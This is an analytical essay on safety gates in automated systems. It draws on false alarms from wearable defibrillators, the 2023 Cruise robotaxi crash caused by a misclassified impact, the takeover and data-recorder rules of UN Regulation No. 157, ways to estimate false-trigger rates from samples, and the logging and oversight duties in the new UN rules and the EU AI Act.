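During VEST, the vests sounded 57,451 alarms, about one for every 31 hours of wear and roughly 2,700 for each person who received an appropriate shock. Nearly three quarters of the people in the vest group had at least one alarm, and almost a tenth had more than 100. The median alarm lasted seven seconds, much shorter than the waiting times used in Berlin, so the vests probably cleared most alarms by continuing to check, without giving a shock.

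Dang and colleagues reviewed the recordings of 134 patients who had a LifeVest between 2014 and 2020. They found 3,019 false alarms in 78 patients, compared with 22 episodes of ventricular tachycardia and one patient with fibrillation. Patients ended 61% of the false alarms with the buttons, and nobody received an inappropriate shock. The gate therefore prevented the worst error, but it interrupted patients many times. Affected patients had an average of 39 false alarms each, with a standard deviation of 170, so a few people had a great many.

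The alarms could also affect the measurement. The stress of having to press the buttons repeatedly often raised patients' heart rates, which the vest uses to help detect dangerous rhythms.

Ten patients stopped wearing the vest early. The known reasons included discomfort, frequent false alarms and one patient's fear of being mistaken for an assassin. One man stopped because of false alarms and then suffered sudden cardiac death. But Dang and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced daily wearing time across the whole group. Patients who wore the vest for longer had more false alarms. Frequent false alarms may lead a few people to stop wearing the vest without changing the average much.

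Shocks are far rarer than alarms. De Sensi and colleagues cite a 2023 review of 12 studies in which 0% to 2% of patients received an inappropriate shock. In a German registry of 19,598 patients, published in 2025, the figure was 0.5%. Counting only shocks would greatly understate how troublesome the vest is for the people who wear it. Cardiovascular Business quotes two editorialists on VEST who want doctors to warn patients about frequent alarms as well as inappropriate shocks before prescribing the vest.

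Signal interference caused about 97% of the Berlin false alarms, and only 102 came from a real heart rhythm that the vest mislabelled. Patients with a stronger signal at the start had fewer alarms from interference, so better fit and skin contact may help more than a different threshold. Dang and colleagues cite a report of fewer false alarms with a newer vest, the ASSURE, which was not yet available in Europe.

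Giving the vest to people at higher risk would also make a larger share of its alarms real, even if its sensors and rules stayed the same. Only one or two in 100 people receive an appropriate shock in the two or three months they typically have a vest. De Sensi and colleagues suggest using heart scans, electrical markers and perhaps AI models to find the patients at highest risk.

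## Cruise, 2023: a fallback chosen by a wrong classification

A defibrillator that cancels a shock goes back to monitoring the rhythm, but a driverless car that has just hit something has to choose between staying where it is and moving out of traffic. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian and stopped. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

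Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission after redacting many technical details. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines from both reports.

The pedestrian was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had crossed the lane of the Cruise car, which had no one inside, and stopped in the next lane because of oncoming traffic. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there and fled.

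| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Its speed (km/h) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 28 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | 30 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.3 | – | The software labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | 31 | The software commands braking and a swerve to the right |
| 0 | 30 | The front bumper hits her; the software records a side impact |
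| 0.23 | – | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | The pull-over begins; the car later reaches 12 km/h |
| 3.8 | – | Traction control activates |
| 5.8 | – | A fault monitor ends the pull-over |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good |

Exponent calculates that a brake command 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her would have avoided the collision completely. The software sent one about half a second later than that. Exponent also writes that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan hit her two seconds before the last chance to brake in time. A human driver would probably have hit her too, because people typically need more than a second to react.

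### How a frontal impact became a side impact

After a collision, Cruise's software classified the object the car had hit as either a large object, such as a motor vehicle, or a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. It also estimated whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right. The software used these labels and other variables to set a severity level, which determined the manoeuvre.

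The software had lost track of the pedestrian, but the missing "pedestrian" label did not change the response, because Cruise treated every small or unidentified object as a vulnerable road user. Assuming the class that needs the most care is a sensible way to handle a doubtful label.

The impact location had no such protection. The software estimated it from the object's tracked position just before contact. The car's lidars, which measure distance with laser light, could barely detect the woman so close to the bumper. Only her raised leg was in view, bent towards the next lane. The resulting track placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

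A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. The software rated the supposed side impact as less severe and selected an "outermost lane stop", a pull-over to the edge of the road.

Even then, the car should not have moved, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position as a place to stop, and the car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. The car would presumably have stayed where it was if either the impact location or the map had been correct.

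A map error lasts until someone corrects it, so it is more likely than a momentary error to coincide with a second, unrelated one. Any Cruise car with the same map could have rejected the same stopping place, so a safe response there depended only on the car labelling the impact correctly.

The published text mentions no confidence score for "side impact" and no check on how well the software had tracked the object. Cruise blacked out much of the collision protocol, so such a check may have existed. If it did, it did not block a label based on a brief view of one leg.

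### Signals that contradicted the label

The car had braked and swerved because its software detected occupied space directly ahead. A quarter of a second later, the software classified the collision as a side impact. Checking whether the two results were consistent would have taken little computation.

When the left front wheel ran over the pedestrian, the anti-lock brakes activated. This is weak evidence by itself, since hard braking can activate them with nobody under the car. But acting on it wrongly would only have kept a stopped car in place a little longer.

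A wide-angle camera on the left showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. As the car pulled over, her body resisted its movement, and traction control activated.

Two seconds later, the left rear wheel's rotation had diverged enough from the other wheels' to put the car into a degraded state, Cruise's term for operation with a fault. Cruise had built the wheel monitor to detect malfunctions, not people. Cruise ranked faults in five levels, from a minor one that could wait for service to a total loss of the main driving system, which called for a quick stop in lane. One of the middle levels called for pulling over.

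Exponent describes the stop as immediate. Koopman points out that the degraded state called for a gradual stop, which fits the three seconds the car took. Without the degraded state, the car might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

The wheel sensors could reveal the problem because they depended on neither the lidars nor the map. However, they could register a mismatch only once the car was moving, so they could only shorten the drag. To prevent it, the software needed evidence available while the car was still stationary, such as the camera view or the record of a pedestrian in the lane moments earlier.

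### A fallback with a classifier of its own

A controller that only brakes needs no information about what went wrong. Once a fallback includes several manoeuvres, the system has to choose between them, which is another classification. If that classification uses the same sensors, tracks and map as the main system, it is most likely to be wrong just after the main system fails.

Ordinary tests can hide this dependence. Suppose, with invented figures, that an impact classifier is right 99% of the time when tracking is good and 60% of the time when it is poor. If tracking is poor in 1% of the test scenes, the classifier scores 98.6%. But poor tracking makes collisions more likely, so it may be present in half of all real ones. The classifier's accuracy in real collisions overall would then be about 80%.

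Engineers can test for the shared failure by deleting or shifting an object's track just before a simulated impact and recording which manoeuvre the fallback selects. They could repeat the test with errors in the map to find combinations of errors like the one in San Francisco.

Better software cannot recover information that the sensors never collected. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note that a robot's sensor placement and body shape determine what it can observe. The space under a car is particularly hard to cover. A fallback that moves the car after a collision needs a way to check that space, or a rule against moving when it cannot.

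### Stopping in lane or pulling over

There is a good case for pulling over after a collision, because other vehicles can hit a car stopped in a traffic lane, and the car can delay an ambulance, possibly the one coming for the person it hit. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the manoeuvre after a collision was meant to minimise both safety risks and disruption. The car pulled over in many cases and stayed where it was in others.

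Cruise also had reason to worry about stationary cars, because San Francisco officials had complained that its robotaxis obstructed emergency crews and blocked roads. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded cars may have influenced the design, though he has no direct evidence. The Waymo blackout two years later showed that stalled robotaxis can do serious harm.

The industry calls the stopped state that such manoeuvres are meant to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the name overstates how safe the state is, since the standard that defines it requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling over lowers the risk from traffic, but it depends on accurate sensing, a correct map and a clear path. NHTSA warns in its recall notice that further movement can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

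Let p be the probability that someone is under the car or touching it, M the harm of moving if someone is there, and S the harm of staying, whether or not anyone is there. If moving is otherwise harmless, staying is better when

p × M > S, or p > S/M.

If M is 1,000 and S is 1 (both figures are invented), a car on a quiet street should stay where it is when p is above 0.1%. On a fast road, where another vehicle could hit it from behind, S might be 50, which would raise the limit to 5%. In San Francisco, the software had just treated the object the car hit as a vulnerable road user. The probability that a person was under or against the car (p) was therefore presumably far above either limit, whichever side the impact was on.

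A car that has stopped can also still pull over a minute later, whereas moving too soon can cause irreversible injuries. The harm of staying grows with time, so it is sensible for the car to stop, gather more evidence and move only once the space around and beneath it is known to be clear. A car on a fast road may have much less time to gather that evidence.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after it detects a collision. Cruise's agents in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. One of them had seen the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps. If the car had waited, an agent could have commanded it to stay stopped.

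A remote agent could still have answered wrongly. Quinn Emanuel reports that the remote centre described the accident as a "minor collision". The car had sent the agents a three-second clip showing only the impact. A cautious design would therefore keep the car stationary if the agent was unsure or did not answer. Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash and asked the remote centre to keep the car in place while they freed the woman.

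### The recall

Cruise stopped its driverless cars on 26 October 2023 and recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems in November. The company said the car in the October crash would have remained stationary with the new version.

Cruise does not explain in the recall report how the update achieves this. The update may estimate the impact location better, or it may keep the car stationary after every collision with a vulnerable road user. Even a better estimate would fail when the tracks are bad enough, but a rule that always keeps the car stationary after such a collision would not depend on that estimate.

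Cruise installed the update in test cars with safety drivers and planned to add it to the driverless fleet before resuming service. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased operations, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). NHTSA had found five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries. Engineers therefore had very few real cases to check how the software behaved after a car hit a person.

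Cruise estimated from simulations and past driving data that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would have one such collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

### What Cruise told regulators

The first recordings to reach Cruise's staff ended too early to show the dragging. One, a 14-second video of the impact, arrived about three minutes after the crash. A 45-second video of the whole event was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify staff until 6:28, after it had processed all the car's other data. By then, an engineer had worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and had told colleagues at 3:45. A recording that ran until the car's final stop, sent at once, would have given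 everyone the full sequence that night.

More than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff played or tried to play the full video at those meetings, but that internet problems probably interrupted it in three of them and staff did not point out the dragging to the regulators. But Cruise employees said that at one meeting, San Francisco's transport, police and fire agencies saw the video without internet problems and discussed the dragging fully with them. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024) states that Cruise gave the agency the full video that day but left the dragging out of its written reports of 3 and 11 October. Cruise added it on 3 November.

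California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff. The company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to report regularly on its operations and safety. It also agreed to pay the California Public Utilities Commission $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) describes this as the maximum penalty, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information.

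Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed by then did not establish that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. Ten months after the report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay a further $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

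## UN Regulation No. 157: hand over, stop and record

Cruise decided for itself when its cars would stop after a collision and when they would move again. UN Regulation No. 157 sets much of this by law for cars with automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on a motorway while the driver does something else. A car model that meets the requirements gets type approval, an official permission for sale that other countries applying the regulation generally accept.

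The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020), and at first it limited the systems to 60 km/h. An amended version, United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. The system may run only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Most of the later changes listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) are technical. One, from June 2025, limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle.

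### What makes the car ask

The confirmation request in this design is a "transition demand", which tells the driver to take over. The car must issue one before a planned event, such as its motorway exit, and as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. It also issues a demand if the system fails, or if the driver unbuckles the seat belt, leaves the seat for more than a second or stops showing signs of being available.

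None of these triggers is a confidence or stability score. The manufacturer declares the types of situation in which the car will ask the driver to take over, and an independent test body assesses the design. A manufacturer can use a score to decide whether lane markings are missing, but the regulation's main text sets no threshold for that score. The closest provision on misclassification is a clause that a single perception malfunction "should not induce hazardous event", and the manufacturer chooses how to meet it.

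The car has to monitor the driver as well as the road. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If the driver is unavailable, the car gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

### From the first signal to the stop

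| Time since the demand began | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Give a visual signal plus a sound or vibration; suspend films and other non-driving activities on its own displays; keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the warning and add vibration, unless the car is standing still |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over, with hazard lights on and braking normally no harder than 4 m/s² |
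| At standstill | Switch the system off and stay put until someone moves the car manually |

In a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once. Otherwise it must wait at least ten seconds, and the main text gives no maximum.

At 130 km/h, a car that keeps its speed covers 361 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² adds another 163 metres, so the car stops 19 seconds and 524 metres after the demand began. The car must issue the demand early enough to complete this sequence before a planned event.

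It cannot do so for a hazard that its sensors have just detected. At 130 km/h, the regulation requires a forward detection range of 150 metres, which the car covers in about four seconds. The system must therefore deal with the hazard itself while it waits for the driver, and it must be able to stop for a blocked lane at any operating speed. The detection range assumes braking at 5 m/s², which takes 130 metres from 130 km/h and leaves about half a second to react. This avoids the deadline problem from the first section, because the car does not need the driver's answer to stay safe.

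If a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h just after the last sign of availability, and the car uses the full 30 and 15 seconds and then waits ten more, it stops after 64 seconds and about 2.1 kilometres. This is acceptable only if the system can handle everything on the way.

### Checking the driver's answer

If the driver takes hold of the wheel but does not steer, brake or accelerate, the car must confirm that the driver is attentive before ending the transition demand, for instance by checking that the driver's eyes are on the road or the mirrors. A driver who is awake and looking can pass this check without understanding why the car issued the demand. The off switch needs protection against accidental use, such as a double press or two simultaneous inputs, like the two buttons on the defibrillator vest.

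If the driver does not respond, the system stops the car where it estimates the risk is lowest. This may be the car's own lane, but a system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach a safer place. If the sensors detect nothing behind the car before this lane change, the system must assume that a vehicle is just beyond their range and approaching fast. For a regular lane, the assumed speed is the speed limit plus 30 km/h, up to 160 km/h. Uber's software, by contrast, assumed that an object would stay still when it had no history for that object.

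Once the car has stopped, it may not move again by itself, and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine. However, the car may drive off automatically after an emergency manoeuvre that ends at a standstill. After a detected collision, it must follow national traffic rules, which may require it to stop, and it must usually issue a transition demand.

### Emergency braking needs no permission

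The car must act without asking the driver when a collision is imminent, which the regulation defines as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid. It then brakes as hard as necessary, up to its full braking power, or steers around the obstacle if that is at least as safe. If the driver tries to switch the system off, the car may delay the switch-off until the danger has passed.

No. 157 has no provision for a hold like Uber's, and one stated purpose of the emergency manoeuvre is to reduce the severity of a collision. But the duty to perform it depends on whether a collision risk exists, and the manufacturer decides how much evidence the software needs before it treats the risk as real. A design that waits for three consistent frames would still delay braking briefly, and it would have to pass the braking tests with that delay.

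The firm requirement for pedestrians is also narrow. The car must avoid someone who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h when its own speed is 60 km/h or less. At higher speeds, it needs only strategies to reduce the potential for a collision. In the Tempe crash, the car and the pedestrian were both moving faster than these limits, and No. 157 would not have allowed the system on that road.

### How quickly drivers take over

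Ten seconds is more than most drivers need to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to resume control. The average in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were faster in urgent situations and when they heard or felt the request, and slower when they were holding a device or looking at another task.

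The last finding shows a gap in No. 157. The regulation requires the car to suspend a film on its built-in screen, but the car has no way to suspend one on the driver's phone.

Many of these experiments confronted drivers with an imminent hazard, which hurries them. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take over without time pressure, and they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest took over after the ten-second point and after the 19-second stop from 130 km/h would have ended. They might still have taken over in time in a real car, because they had no escalating warning and no reason to rush in this experiment.

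A takeover after three seconds meets the regulation's time limit, but the driver may still be steering poorly. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after automation handed back control. A car at 130 km/h travels about 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds.

No. 157 makes some allowance for this. The car may, but need not, reduce its steering support gradually after the handover, and automatic emergency braking must stay on. But the main text sets no standard for how well the driver must drive in the first minute.

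### What the recorder keeps

Every car with the system must carry a data recorder. The driver cannot activate the system unless the recorder works, and if the recorder fails during a drive, the car must issue a transition demand. This is the only one of the cases in which logging is a condition for automated operation.

The recorder stores each activation and deactivation, transition demand, emergency manoeuvre, minimal-risk manoeuvre, detected collision and severe failure. It also records when the car reduces or suppresses the driver's input. Some lane-change events need to be recorded only if a more serious event follows within seconds. Each entry has a type, a date, a time and, where relevant, a reason, and the software version must be identifiable.

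Each entry's timestamp has a resolution of one second and may be off by one second either way. If the error varies between entries, a measured takeover time can be wrong by up to two seconds, which is a large error when the average takeover takes under three. Entries within the same second may share a timestamp as long as their order is clear. If a recorder like this had logged both events in the Cruise crash, it could have shown that the car stopped and then moved, but not that the two events were a twentieth of a second apart.

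The UN text sets no retention period. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones, subject to national rules on data availability. A footnote mentions a possible specification of 2,500 entries, which one country's study equates to six months of use, or about 14 entries a day. The data must survive a crash of the severity used in standard impact tests and remain readable if the car loses power.

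These records can show who was driving and whether the car had prompted the driver to take over. Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports, which shows why an independent record is valuable. But the recorder does not store the classifier's output. It would not have recorded the label changes before the Tempe crash, because label changes are not on its list of events.

### A log that could judge a gate

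The table compares what an engineer would need to evaluate a gate with what No. 157 requires the recorder to store.

| Item | What it is for | Stored under No. 157? |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Lets a reviewer see what was really there | No |
| Label | Shows what the classifier decided | No |
| Score | Shows how doubtful the label was | No |
| Threshold | Shows why the gate acted or held | No, though the software version may help to trace it |
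| Decision | Shows what the car did | Yes, for the listed events |
| Answer | Shows whether and how the driver took over | Yes |
| Delay | Shows whether the answer came in time | Only roughly, from the two recorded times |
| True outcome | Shows whether the decision was right | Only detected collisions |

For each demand that the driver take over, the log required by No. 157 gives only a broad reason, such as "unplanned event", so an investigator cannot tell roadworks from faded markings. Investigators can use the entries to work out the number of demands per hour of automated driving, but not how many were unnecessary. A manufacturer can also keep a fuller log of its own, as Uber did with its test car.

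Storing the score matters even when the gate lets a label through. If engineers want to know what raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.97 would do, they can use the stored scores to count how many more labels the gate would have held. If the log recorded only "passed" or "held", they would have to run the whole fleet again or reprocess stored images.

### The result of an action that never happened

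Even a complete log cannot record what would have happened if a car that stopped because of a doubtful classification had continued. The result of continuing, such as a collision, can be observed only when the car drives on. Banks have the same problem with loans, because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

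When the system holds an action, engineers have to judge separately whether the label was right and whether acting on it would have caused harm. A reviewer can often check the label against the images or later readings taken closer to the object. Harm is harder to judge, because other people would have reacted to the car. Engineers can simulate what would have happened, as Volvo did for the Tempe crash, but the result depends on the movements they assume.

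They could also let a random share of held actions through and observe the results. A bank can afford to do this with small loans, but it would be unsafe for a car that may have a pedestrian ahead. A randomised comparison of two settings that both seem acceptable is easier to defend. MADIT-RIT compared defibrillator settings this way and showed which did better overall, though not what a withheld shock would have done to a particular patient.

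### Estimating false triggers from a sample

Reviewing every held action is usually too expensive, but a random sample is enough to estimate how many were false triggers. In an invented example, a fleet's gates check one million labels in a month, hold 20,000 and pass the rest. Reviewers examine a random sample of 400 held labels. They judge 300 to be right and 80 to be wrong, and cannot tell for the other 20.

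Between 300 and 320 of the 400 sampled holds were therefore false triggers, or 75% to 80%, depending on the unclear cases. Sampling error widens this range to about 70% to 84%, using Wilson's 95% interval at each end, or roughly 14,000 to 17,000 false triggers in the month.

The 75% is the share of holds that were unnecessary. A driver might care more about this figure than an engineer who wants to know how often the gate holds a correct label. To estimate how often that happens, the reviewers also need a sample of the labels that passed. If they examine 1,000 and find five wrong, that suggests about 4,900 wrong labels among the 980,000 that passed. The fleet then had roughly 990,000 correct labels, and the gate held about 15,000 of them, or 1.5%. A report could call either 75% or 1.5% "the false-trigger rate", so it has to state the denominator.

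The same samples give a much less precise estimate of the share of errors the gate caught. The 80 wrong labels among the 400 holds imply about 4,000 caught errors, compared with 4,900 missed. But the estimate of missed errors rests on only five errors in 1,000 labels, and the 95% interval for that error rate runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The gate may have missed anywhere from 2,000 to 11,000 errors, so it could have caught between a quarter and two thirds of all errors. Most of the reviewers' extra time should go to the labels that passed.

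Reviewers may also want more cases from rare conditions. Suppose 2,000 of the holds happened in fog and 18,000 in clear weather, and reviewers take 200 from each group. If half of the fog holds and 80% of the others are false, the plain average is 65%. The correct estimate weights each group by its size:

(2,000 × 0.5 + 18,000 × 0.8) / 20,000 = 77%

None of this works if the sample comes from complaints or crashes, which over-represent cases somebody noticed. Reviewers also make mistakes, and images from a second sensor or from a few seconds later would help them.

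### The UN's global rules for driverless cars

No. 157 depends on a driver in the seat, so it does not fit a robotaxi with only remote staff. In June 2026, a UN forum approved rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations of their kind. The rules exist in two forms because countries belong to two different treaties.

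Draft UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's approvals. A formal notice of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026) gave them six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth do. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that there are 62 parties, so 13 would have to object to block it. An official quoted there expects the regulation to enter into force in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected it to enter into force within about a month of the June vote, but the six-month objection period rules that out.

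The parallel text, a global technical regulation, is for a second treaty whose members include the United States, Canada and China. Members do not have to accept each other's approvals. Each is expected to start a process to adopt all or part of the text, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), but can decline if it explains why in writing.

Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, written safety case and monitoring after sale than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, as the drafting group's co-chair explained in a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This suits gates, whose false triggers mostly show up in ordinary traffic, but it also leaves manufacturers more choice over what to measure. For cars that still need a person to take over, *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security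 company AUTOCRYPT, describes the same default as in No. 157, which is that the car brings itself to a safe state if the person does not respond.

A May 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require the new recorders to keep images as well, from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. Seven seconds would have covered the whole Tempe approach from the first detection. In the Cruise crash, with the impact as the trigger, the images would have included most of the dragging but ended before the car's final stop. The recorders would keep images of a needless hold only if the hold itself counted as a trigger.

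### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets broader duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system safely, and must be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much.

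These duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as some kinds of biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Articles 12 and 14 do not apply directly to cars. The Act leaves vehicles to the type-approval laws, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. For now, therefore, No. 157 sets the logging requirements for EU cars with automated lane keeping.

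The Act's most specific confirmation rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, such as from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The rule is similar to requiring a second answer before a Waymo car passes a school bus. But the minimum log for these systems includes the input only when the search produced a match. A reviewer could use the log to count false matches but not the people the system missed, so the legal minimum leaves the same gap that affects held actions.

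Articles 12 and 14 of the AI Act and the main provisions of No. 157 do not require a company to publish its threshold or measure its false-trigger rate. Article 15 of the Act comes closest, by requiring the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and the metrics used. A company could meet that duty by giving the classifier's overall accuracy, which does not show how many correct labels the gate held back or how many wrong ones it let through. The published summaries of the new UN rules describe audits, performance monitoring and data storage, but mention no duty to publish either figure.
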